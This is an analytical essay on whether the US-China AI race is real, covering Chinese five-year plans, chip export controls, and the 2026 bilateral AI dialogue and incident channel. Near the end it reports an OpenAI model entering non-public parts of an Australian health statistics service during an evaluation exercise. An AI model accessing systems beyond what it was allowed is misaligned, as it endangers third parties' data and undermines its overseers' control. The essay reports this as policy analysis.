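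People with nothing to sell have also made the security case. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an international affairs think tank, argues that authoritarian governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures, so a race they led would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. In this argument, the risk of accidents, which all countries share, is a reason for democracies to stay ahead. Whether the argument is right does not depend on what Nvidia or OpenAI earns from it, but it supports careful leadership much better than it supports dropping the safeguards that are supposed to make democracies safer.

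People's motives are easier to judge when their beliefs cost them money. Nvidia argues for selling chips to China and Anthropic argues for stopping the sales, but each position serves the company's own interests, so we can't infer much about motives from either. Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence of sincerity, because his company had a leading model and would have had to hold back its successors. Given Sacks's point about legal liability, a slowdown would have cost Anthropic less, but surely still something.

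The events of September also complicate the idea that industry controls the narrative of a race with China. Altman had spent years telling officials that America was in a race, and Amodei had argued for keeping China well behind. When both asked for a slowdown, Trump answered with the same argument about China. He may have come to believe the kind of strategic myth that Jack Snyder described. But Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI development speeds up, was also telling him that the danger was exaggerated.

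## Is China racing, and has American policy pushed it to?

Americans have warned since 2017 that China is racing them in AI. Critics of the race narrative think the warning was mostly wrong at first, and fear that repeating it could make it come true. Testing this requires finding out what China was already trying to do and what it has changed since. It also requires separating the effects of American speeches from those of chip controls, which may have worked quite differently.

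### China's plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also aimed "to build China's first-mover advantage". *AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), puts this phrase beside Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Beijing announced its ambition before any of the American chip controls, so the controls can't have caused it.

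The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its goals within five years, and that AI+ fits the way officials imagined AI six years earlier. If he is right, neither ChatGPT nor the chip controls changed official thinking much.

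China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, thinks this understates Beijing's enthusiasm. She writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and she finds a lot of hype in its plans. This enthusiasm doesn't necessarily mean that officials are trying to build AGI.

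China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Only half a sentence is about AGI. After encouraging several other kinds of AI, the plan says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in the translation given in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

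Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls that half-sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy suggests that Beijing hedged because it doubts that today's methods are the only route to AGI, or because it didn't want to build a strategy on a contested idea. But a commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may just mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, had also used the phrase in April 2023. The wording is therefore weak evidence of a new goal.

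The writer Johanna Costigan makes a better point in the DigiChina forum. The Chinese government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for that year only, doesn't mention AGI, so officials seem to regard it as a distant prospect. A government that expected its rival to reach AGI within two years would be unlikely to put the subject off. However, it might keep a crash programme out of its published plans.

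The plan does speed up AI work other than AGI, partly because of rivals. Chorzempa notes its repeated instructions to officials to "accelerate" AI and its references to winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". He finds it strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. Janes, which covers defence, reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, a term the Chinese armed forces were using by 2019 for fighting with AI and autonomous systems. A government can race without aiming at AGI, so the claim that China isn't racing is true, at most, of AGI.

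### Computing power and money

A government that wanted to build AGI quickly would probably gather its best chips in a few places. Transformer finds no concerted attempt to do this in China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan's National Unified Computing Power Network, despite its name, sends work to underused data centres. Local governments had built too many of these, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Spare capacity scattered across provinces can run ordinary AI services but is much less useful for training one enormous model, which needs thousands of closely linked chips.

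Paul Triolo, another contributor, says the plan also proposes to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. Those would suit an AGI project much better. Whether the state builds them, and who gets to use them, will be better evidence of its intentions than the network is.

Comparisons of spending are harder to interpret. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, so this comparison makes the gap look especially large. Alibaba, a much bigger company, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is still only about $18 billion a year, while American companies together spend hundreds of billions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a promise by the state-owned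 Bank of China to provide a trillion yuan for AI. The bank offered this as finance for the whole industry over five years, so little of it may go to advanced models.

Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the advanced chips they want. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman, who supports the chip controls, quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. If the same is true of other Chinese companies, the gap in spending shows that China can't race on the American scale, not that it doesn't want to. How companies divide their scarce chips between training new models and serving customers would be better evidence of what they want.

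### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the fullest case that Americans invented the race in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter published in 2026. He disputes the specific story that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States and use it to gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a simple version of the objection, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

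In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods, though promising, would probably not be enough to reach it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought there was a real race to AGI, but that it was between American companies.

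An unnamed Chinese expert told a meeting described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that AGI interested some people in China but wasn't driving Party policy or private investment, though this is only one person's view. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. China has reportedly told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, which is a step towards such secrecy. But its companies still publish the weights of many of their best models, which a country trying to keep a decisive technology to itself would be unlikely to allow.

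The thesis is convincing about the Chinese government up to 2025, but it doesn't show that Americans invented the rivalry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some competition is inevitable, and Chinese writers readily describe it. Zhou Li's Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) says that the major countries are competing fiercely to seize the commanding heights of future development. Zhou describes an escalating contest between models and reports with some satisfaction that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. In his account, the contest is over prices, openness and electricity supply as well as ability, and it has no finish line. People in both countries frame AI as a rivalry, but the race narrative is much more American.

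### Superintelligence in Chinese

The thesis is weaker on Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong article about Chinese views, reports that by late 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling AI that improves itself a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AGI but not superintelligence, although Wu's speech doesn't fit that very well.

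Chinese researchers don't always mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If that view guided policy, much of the money would go into robots, which take longer to build and test than chatbots.

Official publications have also become more interested in superintelligence. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between a commentator and Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an institute for AI safety and governance. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the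 strongest language about extinction to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article contained no call to slow down, and it may have expressed only the journal's own view.

If growing interest in superintelligence convinces a Chinese leader that it is close, that leader might decide to build it first, or might decide that nobody should build it. The articles in the People's Daily and *Qiushi* draw on people and ideas from AI safety, which gives a slight reason to expect caution.

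Senior Chinese officials have more immediate worries. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could endanger political stability and the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, contrasts this with the American debate about extinction, which China had just dismissed as "fearmongering". But the worries overlap. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers were describing. The Party's fear of losing power gives it a reason to control AI regardless of what Washington says or does.

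### What the chip controls changed

American influence is easiest to see in China's effort to make its own chips. Beijing set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, before any of the American measures. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019, after the United States had punished two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024, after the controls of October 2022. The growing sums suggest that American pressure sped up a policy China would have followed anyway, though chip factories have also become more expensive.

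The Five-Year Plans show a similar shift. Triolo observes that officials drafted the previous plan before the controls and treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation. The new one stresses bottlenecks, secure supply and "decisive breakthroughs", and it promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve self-reliance. Generative AI also took off between the two plans, so the controls can't explain every difference. China's success may explain some of the change in tone. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind.

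Incentives for companies have followed. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly require it.

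Schaefer thinks the controls are also pushing China to get more out of the chips it has. That is plausible, but in February 2022, eight months before the controls, China had already started "East Data, West Computing", a national scheme to move computing to regions with cheap energy.

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* compares the American and Chinese chip industries. In it, Chris McGuire explains that regulations have split them into separate systems, and that the total computing power each can produce matters most. According to its subtitle, Huawei can't catch Nvidia. An American official who accepted that finding would have less reason to hurry, but a Chinese official who read the comparison would see a reason to spend more on factories.

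This looks more like a security dilemma than a self-fulfilling story about AGI. Washington restricted chip exports to protect itself, and Beijing saw that it depended on a hostile supplier, which gave each more reason to distrust the other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the result a snowball effect and expects a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth exports fit that prediction, although they were also a response to tariffs. Triolo warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American approach could start a conflict.

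The controls have probably also slowed Chinese AI for now. A company without enough chips has to train smaller models, and Sun suggests that shortages make it sensible to give models away and compete on efficiency. China can spend more on chip factories without dropping any safety tests. But if the factories succeed, China will be able to race later with chips that the US can't withhold.

### What American words changed

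The most direct testimony about the effect of American rhetoric in China comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan, with its opening line about a race, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

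The comment matches the mechanism that critics describe, but it comes from one unnamed person, who may have wanted to influence the Americans present and didn't name any safeguard that China had weakened as a result. Angela Zhang, a law professor, says in the DigiChina forum that the new Five-Year Plan favours "trigger-based regulation", under which companies can go ahead and regulators step in once a concrete danger appears. She traces this approach to the early years of the Chinese internet, long before the Action Plan, which suggests that it isn't a loosening in response to Washington.

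Some official statements have instead favoured caution and cooperation. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for stronger awareness of AI's risks and said that its development should not be one country's solo but a symphony of global cooperation. Xinhua's *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-being of All Humanity* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, describes the laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses that he wanted. The word "solo" was probably a criticism of Washington. American talk of dominance lets China present itself as the responsible power, and racing publicly would undermine that image.

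Nvidia's H20 chip is a rare case in which rhetoric and export controls moved in different directions. Washington let sales resume in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws, which it denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. This suggests that controls alone don't drive China's push for self-sufficiency. UTS (2025), an Australian university, thought the signal the regulators sent mattered more than whether their suspicion was true, and expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

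American rhetoric may have contributed to this decision. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had just said that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that it helped turn officials against the H20. Chinese regulators had also noticed that some American lawmakers wanted tracking devices in exported chips, and China already wanted to support Huawei. So the remark may have affected when China acted more than what it decided. In any case, the decision was about whose chips to use, not how fast to build AGI.

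Chinese scholars can also dismiss American rhetoric. After Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not solve AI's real problems, including that productivity had hardly risen outside the technology industry. His article, summarised in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), treats the renaming as a distraction rather than a threat to match.

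### Signs of a race that America caused

Beijing setting a deadline for AGI in an annual plan, moving scarce chips from many companies to one project, or stopping companies from publishing their best models would suggest that it had begun racing to AGI. So would exempting companies from the security assessments that public AI services have needed since 2023. None of these changes would show why Beijing was racing, but the events just before them would help explain it.

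| What comes shortly before the change | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| American speeches or orders about dominance, with no new controls | American words |
| Tighter chip controls, with no change in rhetoric | American controls |
| Enough Chinese-made chips for a very large project | An older ambition that shortages had held back |
| A Chinese laboratory shows that its AI can rapidly improve itself | China's own progress |

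Timing alone could mislead, because American speeches are so frequent that almost any Chinese decision will follow one. The most useful internal documents would show officials who had opposed a crash programme changing their minds after an American announcement. Public statements that blame Washington are weaker evidence, since Chinese leaders have an incentive to say that America forced them into something they already wanted to do.

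If China began to race after Washington had relaxed its controls and toned down its language, that would be strong evidence against the critics. This could well happen. Zhipu is trying to build a model that trains itself, and if it succeeds, Chinese leaders may come to believe in a finish line without American policy prompting them to.

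## Has rivalry kept Washington and Beijing from cooperating on AI risk?

Although American and Chinese officials openly treat each other as rivals, by late 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but not to slow down. Critics of the rivalry framing predict that officials who see AI as a contest will think cooperation naive. The simplest version of that prediction, that such officials will agree on nothing, does not fit this record.

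The two governments took two steps toward cooperation before 2026. In May 2024 they held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision. But the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for this commitment in 2021, so at least one assessment that treated AI as a competition recommended an agreement that the rival later made.

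### Groundwork in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 amid open hostility over AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The two delegations still discussed guardrails. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that they planned a protocol of best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Rivals can cooperate on this danger fairly easily because neither has to accuse the other of anything or slow its own work.

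Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the talks, said during the summit that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance". He added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators held the opposite view, that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Neither side offered much evidence, but both explanations were politically useful, because officials are unlikely to look naive at home if they can say the rival asked for the talks.

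Rivalry also gave Washington a reason to talk to Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that safety talks would offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Anyone preparing a net assessment would want that information. But China's delegation presumably wants the same information about the United States, and two delegations that both hope to learn without revealing anything won't exchange much.

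The May summit left the wider relationship vague. In its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China used similar words, but Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

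Supporters of tough competition did not object to such talks. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged, and expected future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful about long-term cooperation on AI.

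### The September agreement

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The first session therefore took place before the presidents announced the dialogue.

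After the visit, both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts. Each includes plans for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange no later than November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while China's State Council called it AI.

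Although the names differ, they should cover the same systems for now. But if the definition Kratsios was drafting for Congress turned out narrower, the two governments could disagree about which incidents belong in the channel.

Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each government would tell the other. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

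Trump had refused a slowdown earlier that month, and he did not change his mind when he accepted the dialogue. He told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was willing to talk to China about AI, but by his own account the rivalry limited what he would agree to.

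Beijing asked for more cooperation in October, when the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not ask for slower development. Such rules could restrain both countries, but they could also give China a larger say over a technology in which American companies lead.

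### Bessent's case for doing both

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which promotes better ties. A year earlier he had said the two countries were "always going to be rivals" but could still do things together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). In the New York speech he applied that idea to AI. He said the two countries needed to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

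He expected the dialogue to cover three practical matters, according to the Treasury text summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The governments would share best practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either country to slowing AI development.

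Bessent described AI as a competition but also said one purpose of the talks was to guard against "shared risks." He treated the speed of development purely as a matter of competition. In his account, the shared risks are accidents, misunderstandings and badly tested models, and governments can deal with them while their companies build as fast as they like. Someone who thinks speed itself causes the accidents would say he left out the most important shared risk.

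His list also set out American expectations, not a joint programme. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over important decisions.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

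The US and Chinese presidents met anyway, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Minimum guardrails" could mean a ban on dangerous models or a promise to keep talking. No list of the guardrails seems to be public, so the agreement is weak evidence of cooperation for now.

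Bessent described the more specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, which the first wording would rule out and the second would probably allow. Involvement is also weaker than control, because an officer who has a few seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but may not control it.

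Even so, the understanding could be more demanding than the nuclear statement of 2024. Armed forces have strong reasons to want fast, autonomous weapons in a conventional war, because an army that has to wait for human approval before firing could lose to one that doesn't. Bessent's claim that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" therefore seems wrong. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

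Trump also used the Shenzhen gathering to reject global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Unlike his September objection to guardrails, which was based on American leadership, this one would apply even if China had no AI industry.

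The chip restrictions did not stop the meeting, but they may make later agreements harder. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Because Washington already restricts China's access to chips, Chinese officials could suspect that a later proposal for a joint slowdown was another attempt to hold China back.

The commitments vary in how well the public record supports them:

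| Date | Commitment | Who has described it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| November 2026 | Exchanges on testing models before release | Bessent, as an expectation |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent |
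| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | BigGo Finance |

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and no session seems to have been publicly reported since. They might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, because Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the first exchange after the September agreement was between two leaders who had an hour to cover all subjects and probably said very little about how to test AI models.

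### How much did the rivalry limit cooperation?

Defenders of the rivalry framing can fairly say that it did not prevent cooperation. The same American officials who wanted to stay ahead of China negotiated the incident channel while accusing China of theft and restricting its access to chips. Two American administrations with very different views of AI safety reached agreements with Xi. Rivalry even helped in some ways, by giving each side a reason to learn about the other and letting each claim that the other had asked for the talks.

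Critics can reply that the two governments cooperated only where it hardly affected who was ahead. An official who cares mainly about the gap between the countries can accept a warning channel or a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because these measures protect both countries without delaying either. A joint limit on training new models would be harder to accept, because it would almost certainly set one country back more than the other. The agreements so far are roughly what one would expect from officials with that priority.

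Americans who show Chinese officials how to test AI models for dangerous abilities may also reveal what American models can do, or help Chinese companies improve theirs. If the United States shares useful methods anyway, it will have accepted a small competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even that. This is a sensible way to start, but it would not show whether either government is willing to accept a disadvantage for safety.

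The lack of a slowdown is weaker evidence against the framing than critics suggest, because it could have several other causes. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax. Neither country has a proven way to check how fast the other is developing AI. China wants AI to help its economy, and when its leaders have called for human control, they have not called for a slowdown. Trump opposes global rules with America's friends as well as with China. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China and dozens of other countries signed.

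Rivalry probably made a slowdown less likely, since Trump cited American leadership as a reason for refusing new guardrails. It is much harder to argue that he would have accepted a slowdown if nobody had described AI as a contest. This evidence contradicts the claim that rivalry makes all cooperation look naive. It fits the narrower claim that rivalry limits cooperation to steps that require little of either government, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

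### Staffing, thresholds and verification

The governments have yet to settle details that would help to show how far they mean to go, including who will answer a warning. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a line between them existed. An AI channel would need people on duty at all hours who understand the technology and can quickly reach both the leadership and the companies. If the governments appoint technical specialists from the bodies that test models, they probably expect to use the channel. A warning could reach someone who knows little about AI if the channel stays with trade negotiators.

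Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations helps because trade officials meet often and have something to lose if relations break down. But it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. China has stopped safety talks over an unrelated dispute before, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A separate office for the AI talks, with its own budget and timetable, would be a sign that both governments wanted them to survive the next dispute.

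They also have to decide what counts as an incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington would have to tell Beijing about this if incidents included any case in which a model enters a system its developers did not mean it to enter, but not if they included only cases that harm the other country. China would learn something about an American model's abilities from such a report.

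A low threshold for reporting would help governments spot dangers early, but it would also expose more secrets and produce more false alarms. With a high one, the channel might go unused until a disaster. A 1971 American–Soviet agreement dealt with a similar problem by naming events that required immediate notice, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government could also use the channel to pass off its own cyberattack as an accident.

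The governments can only share what they know, and a company would usually notice an incident first. An American company might hesitate to report a failure to Washington if Washington would then describe it to China. Rules requiring companies to tell their own government promptly would therefore be a better sign that the channel could work than another promise by the presidents.

Verification is the detail most relevant to a slowdown. The agreements so far either need little verification or would be very hard to verify. A government can't prove that its rival had no incidents to report. An inspector can't easily tell by examining a drone whether a person must approve its attacks, because a software update could remove that requirement. A limit on training runs that need huge data centres might be easier to check. The new American restrictions on rented computing power may even help, because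 data centre operators that have to identify Chinese customers could learn to keep the records an inspector would need.

If officials from both countries began working out how to check such a limit, it would be good evidence that the present talks could lead to restraint. If they refused, their reasons would matter. U.S. officials who objected because China could cheat might accept the limit once inspectors could catch cheating. Others might reject even a verifiable limit that burdened both countries about equally, because they think the United States must stay ahead, as critics of the rivalry framing predict. Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit like that, so nobody knows how many officials hold each view.
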